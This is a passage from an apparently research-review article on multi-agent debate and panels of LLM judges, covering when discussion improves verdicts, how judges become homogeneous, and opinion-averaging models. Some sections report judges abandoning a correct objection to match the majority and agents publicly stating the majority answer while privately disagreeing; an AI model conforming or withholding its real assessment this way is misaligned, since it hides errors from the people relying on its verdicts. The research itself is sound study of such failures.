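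- The true interpretation leads to the right answer more often than any other does.
- The task itself is most probable under the true interpretation.
- No agent rules out any interpretation in advance.
- Responses are independent of one another once the interpretation is fixed.
- At least one initial response is strongly consistent with the true interpretation.

As worded, the first theorem also holds only if the remaining responses are comparable. Suppose there are two interpretations and seven responses, one twice as likely under the true interpretation and six twice as likely under the false one. Together the responses favour the false interpretation by 32 to 1, so the agent would do better reading seven uninformative responses. The second theorem has a similar gap, because a wrong minority with strong arguments can persuade a right majority whose arguments are weak.

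#### Are the responses independent?

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared bias would violate the independence assumption, but consider the assumption reasonable for agents that answer in parallel. Kohli's judges also answered in parallel, yet they shared many errors. The assumption is even harder to defend after the first exchange, because all the agents have read the same responses and may repeat the same arguments.

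Repeating an argument can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three agents each give an argument that is twice as likely under the false interpretation, and a fourth gives one that is five times as likely under the true one. An agent that treats all four as independent multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 and favours the false interpretation by 8 to 5. But if the first three are the same argument repeated, the evidence favours the true interpretation by 5 to 2.

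#### Does anyone start with the right idea?

A correct starting point is common but far from guaranteed. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that five sampled answers included a right one on 79 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that panels of four newer agents had a right answer at the start on 84 percent of questions. These figures overstate the support for the assumption, because an agent can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

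When this assumption fails, discussion does little worse than voting, since the vote is wrong on those questions too. Zhao and colleagues found that discussion still produced the right answer in 7 to 10 percent of such cases. A failure of independence is more serious, because it can turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

### What the disagreement comes down to

The two theories are compatible, as Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Discussion is neutral if agents only pool their answers symmetrically, but it can correct errors if some responses contain better evidence than others.

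A small extension of the counting model makes this precise. Suppose an agent reads one answer, which is right with probability p. It adds weight a to that answer if it is right and weight b if it is wrong. The expected change in its belief in the right answer is

p(1 − p)S × [1/(S + b) − 1/(S + a)]

If a equals b, the change is zero, as Choi and colleagues found. If right answers come with more convincing reasons, a is larger than b and belief in the right answer tends to rise. With p = 0.6, S = 1, a = 2 and b = 1, it rises by four percentage points. If wrong answers come with more convincing reasons, belief in the right answer falls. Whether discussion helps therefore depends on an empirical question, which is whether correct reasons persuade a model more than incorrect ones.

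Breaking the symmetry doesn't settle whether discussion improves a verdict. In the system of Yoa and colleagues, a leading agent answers alone and consults peers, one at a time, only if it is unsure. The neutrality theorem no longer applies to this leader, but a persuasive and mistaken peer could still make its answer worse. To prove improvement, Yoa and colleagues assume that a correct peer response helps and that consulting peers does no harm on average when none is correct.

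### Whether correct reasons persuade more

Zhao and colleagues tested this directly with two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Redux (many subjects). For each model and question set, they drew 50 saved discussions whose initial answers included at least one right and one wrong. They kept the question, the agent, its first response and the candidate answers fixed, and changed only what the agent read from its peers.

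The agent read either correct reasoning, wrong reasoning of the same length, or neutral text. The researchers removed every stated answer and reference to an option so the agent could not copy a letter. They measured the log-odds of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of the wrong answers. The average shifts below follow from the differences they report.

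| Model and questions | Shift after correct reasoning | Shift after wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | +5.7 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Redux | +5.9 | +0.4 |
| OLMo3-7B, GPQA | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| OLMo3-7B, MMLU-Redux | +2.2 | +0.1 |

Correct reasoning multiplied the odds of the right answer by more than five even where it produced the smallest shift, 1.7. Wrong reasoning barely moved the agents, and in three of the four cases it moved them slightly towards the right answer. The benefit of correct reasoning exceeded the harm of wrong reasoning in all four cases, with 95 percent confidence intervals above zero.

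Zhao and colleagues give more prominence to the gap between the two columns, but that gap would be positive even for an agent that believed every argument equally. Comparing benefit with harm tests the crux better. However, the agents gave the right answer only about a third of the time after neutral text, so wrong reasoning could often do little further harm. A stricter test would start with agents that were right and measure how often bad arguments made them change their answer.

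Complete discussions give some evidence on that. In one run on 300 MMLU-Redux questions, the initial vote of a Qwen3-4B panel was right on 217. On 35 others, the vote was wrong but at least one agent was right, and discussion corrected 16 of these. It also corrected two answers where every agent had initially been wrong, but changed six from right to wrong. The net gain was 12 questions, or four percentage points. The six losses are under 3 percent of the vote's correct answers, so this panel rarely abandoned a correct majority.

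Such gains require both correct proposals and an ability to recognise them. To get more correct proposals, Zhao and colleagues made small random changes to a model's weights and selected four variants that tended to solve different questions. Averaged over five runs, panels of these variants were one to two points more accurate after discussion than panels of identical agents. But on one set of maths problems, all four kinds of OLMo panel were less accurate after discussion than in their initial votes, even though a minority of agents had the correct answer on 3 to 6 percent of questions.

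The gains also came early. Averaged over four kinds of panel and five question sets, accuracy was 76.5 percent before discussion, 78.0 after one round, 78.5 after three and 78.2 after five, with the same tie-breaking judge each time. Meanwhile, the share of unanimous panels rose from 66 to 96 percent. The comparison did not include agents retrying alone, so part of the early gain may come from the second attempt rather than the discussion.

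### Training agents to criticise and to report confidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extended the counting model with a "private critique", extra weight that an agent assigns after examining the arguments. The critique has an advantage δ if it gives the right answer more weight than the agent's current belief would. The expected belief then rises in each round by

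δ / (S + C)

where S is the weight already accumulated and C is the weight added in that round. Because S keeps growing, the same advantage buys less each time. If C equals the starting weight, the third round adds half as much as the first. Liu and colleagues combine this with growing correlation between agents to explain why accuracy often peaks early and then declines. The diminishing gains depend on the assumption that beliefs harden as evidence accumulates, which may not suit a system like WideDeep, whose judges receive only the previous layer's evaluations.

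To increase the advantage, they trained a model on pairs of its own solutions to maths problems, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer after reading both. They then had five copies of the model hold one round of discussion on four sets of competition problems. With ordinary training, discussion changed the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B panels from 54.2 to 53.6 percent. With the new training, it raised accuracy from 56.7 to 61.6 percent. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, discussion added 3.5 points with the new training and 0.1 with ordinary training.

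The average gives equal weight to sets of very different sizes. On the largest, MATH500, discussion added only 0.2 points for the trained 8B model. Most of the improvement came from three small competition sets, where a few points correspond to one to three problems. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces the noise from random variation in the answers but not the noise from having so few problems.

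Agents can also give right answers more influence by weighting each answer by its stated confidence. Zhu and colleagues proved that this raises the expected belief in the right answer if confident answers are more often right. Models often overstate their confidence, so the researchers trained them to give scores from 0 to 10 that matched their accuracy, and to use other agents' scores when revising their answers.

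The effect of the confidence reward is clearest in a comparison with agents trained to choose among answers without it. Across eight reported results per model, the reward added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage over an untrained model's majority vote was similar, but that comparison mixes the effect of confidence with that of the extra training.

Zhu and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers and starting the discussion with the five most varied. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79 to 91 percent. Average accuracy was only about one point above a plain vote. Extra right answers helped little when the agents could not identify them.

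### From exam questions to verdicts

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer. The experiments of Choi and colleagues include one judging task, a choice between two texts, but it is nearly useless for comparing methods because most scores were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A vote scored 49 percent with Qwen and 50 percent with Llama, and discussion ended within three points of guessing for both. Three GPT-4 agents did a little better, scoring 56 percent with a vote and 55 percent after three rounds of discussion.

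Making sure that someone proposes the right answer matters less in judging, because there are only two or three possible verdicts. If a panel splits on a two-way choice, at least one judge has already given the right verdict, and the difficulty is to tell which side has the better reasons. Choosing judges for variety could even do harm, since a panel of five picked this way from ten would always include a lone dissenter, whether or not the dissent had merit.

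Some verdicts are easier to check than others. A judge that checks a sum, a quotation or a piece of code can point to a specific mistake that other judges can verify. The results on correct reasoning should apply best to such cases. Training for criticism and confidence could apply too, if reliable labels are available for the reward.

People often disagree on matters of taste, so judges trained on their labels would partly learn to predict the annotators' quirks. If two answers differ only in tone or emphasis, the reasons for the preferred one may be no more convincing than the reasons against it. In that case the counting model is probably the better guide, and it implies that a vote before discussion would be more accurate than a vote after it.

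## How judges come to give the same answers

Zhang and colleagues suspected that WideDeep's third layer failed because the judges had become homogeneous, but they did not measure homogeneity. Researchers have since measured it in at least four ways, and the judges on a panel can become more alike by one measure while staying varied by another.

### Four measures of homogeneity

| Measure | What researchers compare | Requires right answers |
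|---|---|---|
| Equal verdicts | How often judges give the same label or score | No |
| Correlated errors | Whether judges are wrong on the same items | Yes |
| Similar reasons | How close the judges' explanations are in meaning | No |
| Spread of opinion | The variance of positions on a scale, or the entropy of the votes | No |

Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of judges holding each position. It is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they are evenly split. Variance can shrink while the judges still disagree. Scores of 2, 5 and 8 have a variance of 6, and scores of 4, 5 and 6 have a variance of 0.67, but no two judges give the same score in either case.

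Judges can also agree about the attributes of two answers but disagree about which answer is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared the overall choices of 19 judges with their opinions on individual attributes of the answers. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the attributes, compared with 91.9 percent when they preferred the same one. The judges apparently assessed the attributes similarly but weighted them differently.

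Language models can also give similar reasons without communicating. *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that essays written independently by language models reused the same supporting reasons more often than essays by people did. How similar the ideas appear can also depend on which texts researchers compare. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), ideas within one discussion grew more varied from round to round, while ideas from separate discussions stayed similar.

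### Agreeing on the truth and agreeing on an error

Only error correlation uses the right answers, so the other three measures cannot distinguish a panel that has found the truth from one that has settled on a mistake. Shu's *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment that includes both cases. Seven judges from seven providers decided whether short programs were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of discussion. An extensive set of tests supplied the right answers. Shu began with 600 programs but kept only the 291 for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. Most of the dropped programs were contested.

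The share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5 percent to 95.2 percent after the first exchange and to 99.3 percent after the third. The majority changed from wrong to right in two cases and never from right to wrong. Most dissenters who switched to the majority's answer were correcting a mistake, since the majority was right on about 92 percent of the programs from the start.

But the number of unanimous errors rose from 8 to 22. In one example, a judge found a real bug but then dropped its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". When a dissenter gives in, the final votes look the same whether its objection was right or wrong.

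Shu argues that discussion destroyed a useful warning, because two thirds of the panel's initial errors came with a split vote. But split votes were so common that they gave little warning here. By Shu's figures, the majority was wrong on about 9 percent of split votes and 7 percent of unanimous ones. Narrow splits were more informative, since across all 600 programs, majorities of four to three were right 65.3 percent of the time and larger ones 85.5 percent. The loss of dissent mattered more in a smaller test on 141 maths problems, where the error rate of unanimous verdicts rose from about 1 to 5 percent after one exchange.

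Judges can also reach a false consensus without any contact. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch to investors for a Chinese company selling after-school tutoring. Leading models, working separately, gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its format and projections. None took account of China's 2021 ban on this kind of business. When the researchers had the judges write down relevant background knowledge before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9. At least two of the models evidently had information about the ban that they hadn't used the first time.

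Agreement among judges is better evidence when the criterion is easy to check. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.356, almost the same as the human raters' (0.357), but the correlation between judges and human raters was only 0.207. On whether an answer met the task's verifiable requirements, judges and human raters correlated at 0.418, close to the 0.474 among human raters.

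### Agreement produced by the rubric

Some of the agreement comes from the rubric, the written criteria the judges receive. When Song and colleagues had each judge write its own rubric, the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) restored 62 percent of the agreement. Agreement that depends on a shared rubric can still be real, because judges with different criteria are partly judging different things.

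Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a clearer rubric would make judges agree more with experts as well as with one another. They divided each rubric into small criteria and identified those on which five judges from three providers disagreed most. A model then rewrote only those criteria, using the judges' verdicts and reasons but no human labels. On a set of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Agreement with experts, measured by the rank correlation Kendall's tau, went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within the margin of error.

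As a control, Han and Kim rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random. Alpha stayed at 0.572, so the gain in agreement came from targeting the disputed criteria. Kendall's tau was slightly higher in the control, at 0.516, but chance could explain the difference. The rewriting model could limit an unclear criterion to one reading, but it had no information about which reading the experts had used.

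A small benefit is still possible, since the 95 percent interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to 0.021. The procedure also did not clearly change either kind of agreement on medical conversations or chatbot dialogue. This is unsurprising for the medical conversations, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15 percent of the items.

A shared rubric can lead very different kinds of judges to the same answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave the same criteria to language models and to a classifier called Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasons. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its error. Independent errors would have matched about 50 percent of the time. The shared wording could have produced this overlap, but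 so could similar training, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### Three judges with the same model and the same evidence

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a panel of three judges that shared nearly everything. All were copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, and they decided whether a given text supported a claim. One was a skeptic that looked for contradictions, one an advocate that accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and one a domain expert that checked that the evidence covered every detail. They judged separately in the first round and read one another's arguments before the second. A fixed rule then combined their verdicts, normally by majority.

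The table compares the panel with a single judge on six benchmarks containing 1,950 items in all. The last two columns show how the share of correct verdicts changed for claims the evidence supports and for claims it does not. All changes are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Single judge | Panel | Change in accuracy | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
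| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

The gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact are statistically significant. But the single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model from the panel's, so these differences could reflect the change of model as well as the effect of discussion.

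Ji also compared the panel with a single reasoning-model judge on three of the benchmarks. The panel scored 1.3 points lower on VitaminC and 2.3 points lower on both WiCE and RAGTruth. Ji describes only the single judge as having changed, but the panel seems to have changed too. The reasoning model scored 90.9 percent on VitaminC, which would put the original panel 5.6 points behind, not 1.3. If the new panel also ran on the reasoning model, it did slightly worse than one copy of that model on all three benchmarks.

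#### A new threshold or new information?

Ji concludes that discussion mostly shifts the panel's decision threshold, meaning how much support it requires before accepting a claim. A stricter threshold should catch more unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones. RAGTruth and WiCE fit this pattern. VitaminC does not fit well, because the panel accepted many more supported claims while doing hardly any worse on unsupported ones. On SciFact, the panel got worse on both kinds of claim. These changes also reflect the difference between the two models.

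The arguments themselves provide more direct evidence. Ji used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The median distance between a second-round argument and everything the judge could have read from the first round was 0.068, where zero means no new content. A typical second-round argument therefore mostly restated earlier ones. However, a useful change can still produce a small distance, since correcting a single date may decide a case while barely altering the text.

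The judges' errors overlapped heavily. Across all six benchmarks, the error correlation was 0.86 between the advocate and the expert, 0.65 between the skeptic and the expert, and 0.52 between the skeptic and the advocate. By the Kish formula, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. On WiCE the skeptic was more independent, and its error correlation with the advocate was 0.29, but it could seldom affect the result because the other two usually formed a majority.

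To test whether poor role prompts caused the panel's failures, Ji had a model study the failures and rewrite the prompts in seven ways. On 120 new items, the panel got 64 right with the original prompts and 71 with the best rewrite. The original panel had abstained on all seven of the extra items. The panel got 49 items wrong under the original prompts and every rewrite, and on 40 of these it failed to accept a supported claim.

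The benchmarks may account for part of that. About ten of the 40 probably come from Composed, where each item joins four claims that must all have support. The panel accepted only 3.8 percent of the Composed items it should have accepted, which could mean that the items are flawed as well as the judges.

One result suggests that discussion helps. On WiCE, the panel reached 83.6 percent accuracy when the judges could read the previous round and 78.8 percent when they could not. Both conditions used the same model, so this comparison is better evidence about interaction than the main table. Ji gives no margin of error for the difference, which amounts to 24 items if the test used all 500. Second-round arguments that add little new content can still help if they point a judge to something it had overlooked.

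### Groups compared with the same agents alone

Ji's panels had no full comparison with judges answering alone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) built their experiment around that comparison in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. Twenty-five copies of a small open model discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political left and right for ten rounds. Each copy had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and a starting position between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for), with the two sides evenly balanced. In the solo runs, the same copies answered the same number of times, but each saw only its own previous reply.

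The researchers compared 108 group runs with matching solo runs, using three models, four topics, three random starting set-ups and three communication networks. Matching solo and group runs shared their first-round replies, so they started with the same spread of opinion. Another model identified the position in each reply.

Groups ended with less variance in 98 of the 108 comparisons. The solo agents also converged, losing 44 percent of their variance on average, from 0.573 to 0.324, while the groups ended at 0.113. If the two effects add up, about 54 percent of the groups' loss would have happened without contact, and interaction accounts for the other 46 percent.

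The drop in solo variance may partly come from the prompts. Nearly all of it occurred between the first and second rounds, and only the first-round prompt included an instruction for agents to match the strength of their wording to their position. After the second round, solo variance stayed level while group variance kept falling.

Interaction also changed where opinions ended up. Solo agents became more moderate, but groups became more extreme on average. In 53 group runs, every agent that still held a position finished on the same side. The starting positions were balanced, so agents that only averaged their neighbours' views would have ended near neutral.

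#### Three ways of delaying the loss

Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to the procedure:

- Private Anchor has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one. The public prompt then tells the agent how strongly to rely on its own view, and the instruction becomes stronger when several neighbours seem to have shifted together just to follow the group.
- Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate (OBMRD) removes names, merges near-duplicate arguments and brings back recent arguments for a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and changes position only if both answers move the same way. Agents that stop changing receive an argument for the opposite side.
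- Role-Grounding Reasoning has each agent first write a sentence about the everyday concerns of its role and then reason from it. The prompt adds that the number of people holding a view is not a reason to accept it.

| Procedure | Variance after ten rounds | Runs with more variance than ordinary discussion | Average round at which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.113 | – | 2.84 |
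| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.88 |
| OBMRD | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 3.95 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.64 |

All three methods delayed the loss of variance by about one round, but none prevented it. OBMRD preserved the most variance, partly because its rule blocks many changes of position whether or not the arguments for them are good. Role-Grounding Reasoning came fairly close without extra calls. Under Private Anchor, the private replies lost half their variance after 2.85 rounds on average, as early as in ordinary discussion, so the method mainly delayed the loss in the agents' public replies.

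These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The topics also have no right answers, so the loss of variance isn't evidence of lower accuracy. On a question of fact, a good discussion should reduce the spread of opinion.

#### Hiding a disagreement or giving it up

The difference between public and private replies matters because a judge that only hides its disagreement could still help to correct the panel later. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. Having done so, it adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer at a net rate γ. A small minority with the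 right answer then grows in each round by the factor

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows only if c, the share of disagreements that agents hide, is below γ / (γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the right answer can spread if agents hide less than about 55 percent of their disagreements.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on tasks in which each agent held different clues, and asked agents for their private answers in separate calls. Discussion helped less the further c rose above the threshold. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer removed nearly all of the benefit. Forcing them to always state their private answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already stated their private answers in public. Once such models no longer disagree in private, asking them to speak honestly can't recover the disagreement.

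### The model, the interaction and the evidence

Shu's experiment includes the most useful controls for separating these causes. The judges gave second verdicts on the same 280 programs under each of several conditions. The last two percentages are derived from the differences Shu reports.

| What judges received before the second verdict | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43.2% |
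| A request to look again, with nothing from other judges | 83.6% |
| Invented verdicts unrelated to the program | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

About 80 percent of the increase came from judges looking again without contact with one another. Seeing the real verdicts added six percentage points, and reading the reasons added about four more. The reasons also made the prompts longer, so persuasion may not explain all of that last gain.

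Shu also reports that when judges changed their verdicts after seeing invented ones, 89.5 percent of the changes were towards the invented majority, and takes this as a sign that judges follow whatever they see. But each invented verdict had an 82 percent chance of being "correct", so about 99 percent of the invented majorities said "correct". The figure therefore shows little except that most changes went from "incorrect" to "correct", which might also happen if judges simply looked again.

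Shu's and Fadel's experiments suggest that more than half of the sameness arises without interaction, about 80 percent in Shu's and 54 percent in Fadel's. The models' shared tendencies probably explain much of this, but not all, since Shu's judges were seven different models and some of them must have agreed on a second look because the program was plainly correct. Interaction accounts for the remaining 20 and 46 percent. Its larger share in Fadel's experiment makes sense, because a contested topic has no right answer that agents could each reach on their own.

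The contribution of shared evidence is harder to estimate, because neither experiment varied the evidence while keeping the model and the interaction the same. Ji's 49 persistent errors could come from the shared model, the shared text or the labels. Discussion can even cause a group to drop evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts about ethical disputes and news issues and counted how many important facts still appeared in anyone's replies after three rounds. About half to three quarters of the important facts had disappeared with GPT-4.1, and 22 to 38 percent with Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5.

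An agent may still rely on a fact it no longer mentions, so the count probably overstates the loss. In a system like WideDeep, where every layer receives the question and answers again, only the judges' own observations can be lost this way.

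## Is the loss from extra layers a form of overfitting?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on a set of examples. A model overfits when its parameters capture noise in those examples, so that its error on them falls while its error on new data rises. For instance, a curve with ten parameters can pass through ten noisy measurements and still predict an eleventh badly. Zhang and colleagues suggested that something similar happened to their third-layer judges.

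### What a panel of judges could overfit

Overfitting can only happen when parameters are fitted to examples. WideDeep involves no training and no labels, so its extra layers cannot overfit. The underlying model may have overfitted its own training data, but that would affect one-layer and three-layer panels alike.

The choice of depth can overfit, however, because researchers use labels to make it. Anyone who tries fifteen panels on 300 labelled items and keeps the best is fitting width and depth to those items. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, chance alone could move each panel's score by about six items. The best of fifteen equally good panels would then lead their average by about ten items, or by about five with half as much noise. The winner in the WideDeep experiment led the average by just under six.

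This kind of overfitting makes the winning panel look better than it will be on new items, and a larger test set reduces this effect. It doesn't make a third layer harmful.

### Deep networks can fail without overfitting

Zhang and colleagues cite ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks, as an example of the benefits of depth. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced ResNet, also shows that extra layers can do harm without overfitting. The researchers trained ordinary networks on 1.28 million labelled photographs. The error on new photographs was 27.94 percent with 18 layers and 28.54 percent with 34. If the deeper network had been overfitting, its training error should have been lower than the shallower network's, but it was higher throughout training. The researchers found the same pattern with 20 and 56 layers on a smaller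 set of images, and concluded that overfitting was not the cause.

In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and passing the result through the extra ones unchanged, but training did not find such a solution. The researchers then added shortcuts that add each block's input to its output, which makes it easy for a block to pass its input on unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 percent, compared with 27.88 percent for 18 layers.

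The paper also includes a result that its authors do attribute to overfitting. A network with 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1 percent but misclassified 7.93 percent of the test images. A 110-layer network with a similar training error and less than a tenth as many parameters misclassified 6.43 percent.

Both kinds of failure arise in training, so neither can occur in WideDeep. But the argument about copying still applies. A third-layer judge has its own second-layer evaluation in its prompt and could repeat it, which would leave the panel's verdict unchanged. If a third layer really lowers accuracy, some judges must be changing correct verdicts to wrong ones.

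### Repeated averaging

A closer comparison is a model of group opinion that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other members' opinions. Suppose three judges score an answer 8, 5 and 2, and each gives a weight of 0.5 to its own score and 0.25 to each of the others. The first judge's next score is

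0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.75

and the other two judges move to 5 and 4.25. After another round, the scores are about 5.19, 5 and 4.81. The mean stays at 5, while each round removes three quarters of the remaining spread. The first exchange therefore removes 75 percent of the original spread, the second about 19 percent and the third about 5 percent.

Averaging can still change a majority vote. In the earlier example of 3.8 and 3.11, two of the four judges preferred the wrong answer by one point, one had the answers level, and one preferred the right answer by eight points. If each judge gives half the weight to its own scores and splits the rest equally, all four prefer the right answer after one round, by between 0.67 and 3.67 points. Further rounds change nothing, because every judge is already on the same side as the mean. Averaging can thus make a second layer useful and a third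 useless, even if no judge understands another's reasons. (Had the extreme judge been wrong, averaging would have spread its mistake instead.)

This matches the flat accuracy between two and three layers, but it doesn't explain a loss. It also fits poorly with the changes in Macro-F1, which depends heavily on recognising ties. If the panel's ties came mainly from evenly split votes, averaging should have removed most of them in the second layer, but Macro-F1 rose in that layer and fell in the third.

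### Do language models average?

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and another model scored their opinions. Disagreement shrank roughly exponentially, and the number of rounds it took to halve was close to the theoretical value,

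t = ln 2 / (−ln |λ|)

where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, ranked by absolute value. In the three-judge example, λ is 0.25, the share of the spread that remains after each round. The match is partly a result of the instructions, since the prompts told agents how much weight to give their own opinions. Without those numbers, the agents ended up about twice as far apart.

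The model's forecasts of whether a group would end up for, neutral or against were right 32 percent of the time, about as often as random guesses. Groups tended to move against bitcoin and towards veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

The theory also fits some language models better than others. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports a close fit for DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 but a poor one for Mistral Large.

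Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, added a constant pull towards an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. In simplified form,

next opinion = (1 − β) × weighted average + β × b

where b is the model's default opinion and β is the strength of the pull. They fitted several such equations to discussions among 30 agents, using three model families and three topics. Including the pull reduced the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88 percent, although it did not help in one of the nine combinations. Versions that left out all influence between agents sometimes predicted best. Probine and colleagues caution that the pull may partly reflect their prompts and their method of measuring opinions.

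The pull is one way a third layer could do harm. The table continues the three-judge example with invented values of 7 for the default score and 0.2 for β.

| Layer | Averaging only | Averaging with a pull towards 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 5, 2 (mean 5) | 8, 5, 2 (mean 5) |
| Second | 5.75, 5, 4.25 (mean 5) | 6.00, 5.40, 4.80 (mean 5.40) |
| Third | 5.19, 5, 4.81 (mean 5) | 5.84, 5.72, 5.60 (mean 5.72) |
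| Fourth | 5.05, 5, 4.95 (mean 5) | 6.00, 5.98, 5.95 (mean 5.98) |

With the pull, the judges nearly agree by the third layer, but their mean score keeps rising. Each layer makes the panel less accurate if people would have given the answer a 5, and more accurate if they would have given it a 7.

### Over-smoothing in graph networks

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar process in graph neural networks, which handle data made of linked items (nodes), such as papers that cite one another. In a common design, each layer replaces a node's numbers with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', then transforms the result. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) showed that averaging helps at first because linked papers tend to be about the same subject. Averaging therefore makes papers within a subject more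 alike and easier to classify. On a citation dataset, it raised accuracy from 53 to 71 percent in one-layer networks and from 56 to 80 percent in two-layer networks.

They also proved that repeated averaging eventually erases the differences among connected nodes, except those due to how many links each node has. This is called over-smoothing. They illustrated it with a social network of 34 members of a karate club that had split into two factions. In untrained networks with random weights, one layer separated the factions poorly and two layers separated them fairly well, while three to five layers mixed them together.

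The close resemblance to WideDeep's best depth is probably a coincidence. In a graph network, different nodes can have different correct labels, so over-smoothing destroys information needed to tell them apart. The judges on a panel all evaluate the same item, which has one correct verdict, so making them agree does not mix up different items, and nothing is lost if their average is right. Over-smoothing is therefore a better explanation for why judges converge than for why they would become less accurate.

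The loss from extra layers differs from overfitting in at least one measurable way, since overfitting would keep training accuracy high. *Solving Oversmoothing in GNNs via Nonlocal Message Passing* (Guan and He, 2025) defines over-smoothing as an exponential decline, from layer to layer, in a measure of how much nodes differ. This decline occurs even in untrained networks. In one of the paper's designs, training accuracy fell from 97 percent with two layers to 32 percent with 256, and test accuracy fell from 88 to 30 percent.

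Even in graph networks, over-smoothing may not cause the loss of accuracy. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* that researchers have blamed it for losses caused by vanishing gradients, in which the signal that guides training fades as it passes back through many layers. They found that standard remedies, including shortcuts like those in ResNet, let deep graph networks work without losing accuracy. Similarly, if homogeneity and lower accuracy appeared in the same layer of WideDeep, that alone would not show that homogeneity lowered the accuracy.

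### Groups that become more extreme

An average of opinions cannot fall outside their range. If all group members have equal influence, repeated averaging also can't increase their average distance from neutral. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, which measured opinions from −1 to +1, that distance rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups and fell to 0.60 among agents working alone. All 21 groups that reached complete agreement did so at one end of the scale. Averaging could produce this only if agents already at that end had almost all the influence. A pull towards the model's default opinion isn't enough to explain the results either, since it should also have made the solo agents more extreme.

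The speed of convergence does not fit simple averaging well. Between 62 and 69 percent of the groups' total loss of variance had occurred after one exchange. DeGroot's model also converges rapidly at first, but the solo agents had lost almost as much variance by that point, so most of the early drop didn't require an exchange. In groups where everyone read everyone else, the variance then fell by an average of only about 15 percent per round, whereas averaging with fixed weights would have kept reducing it at the initial rate.

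### Herding

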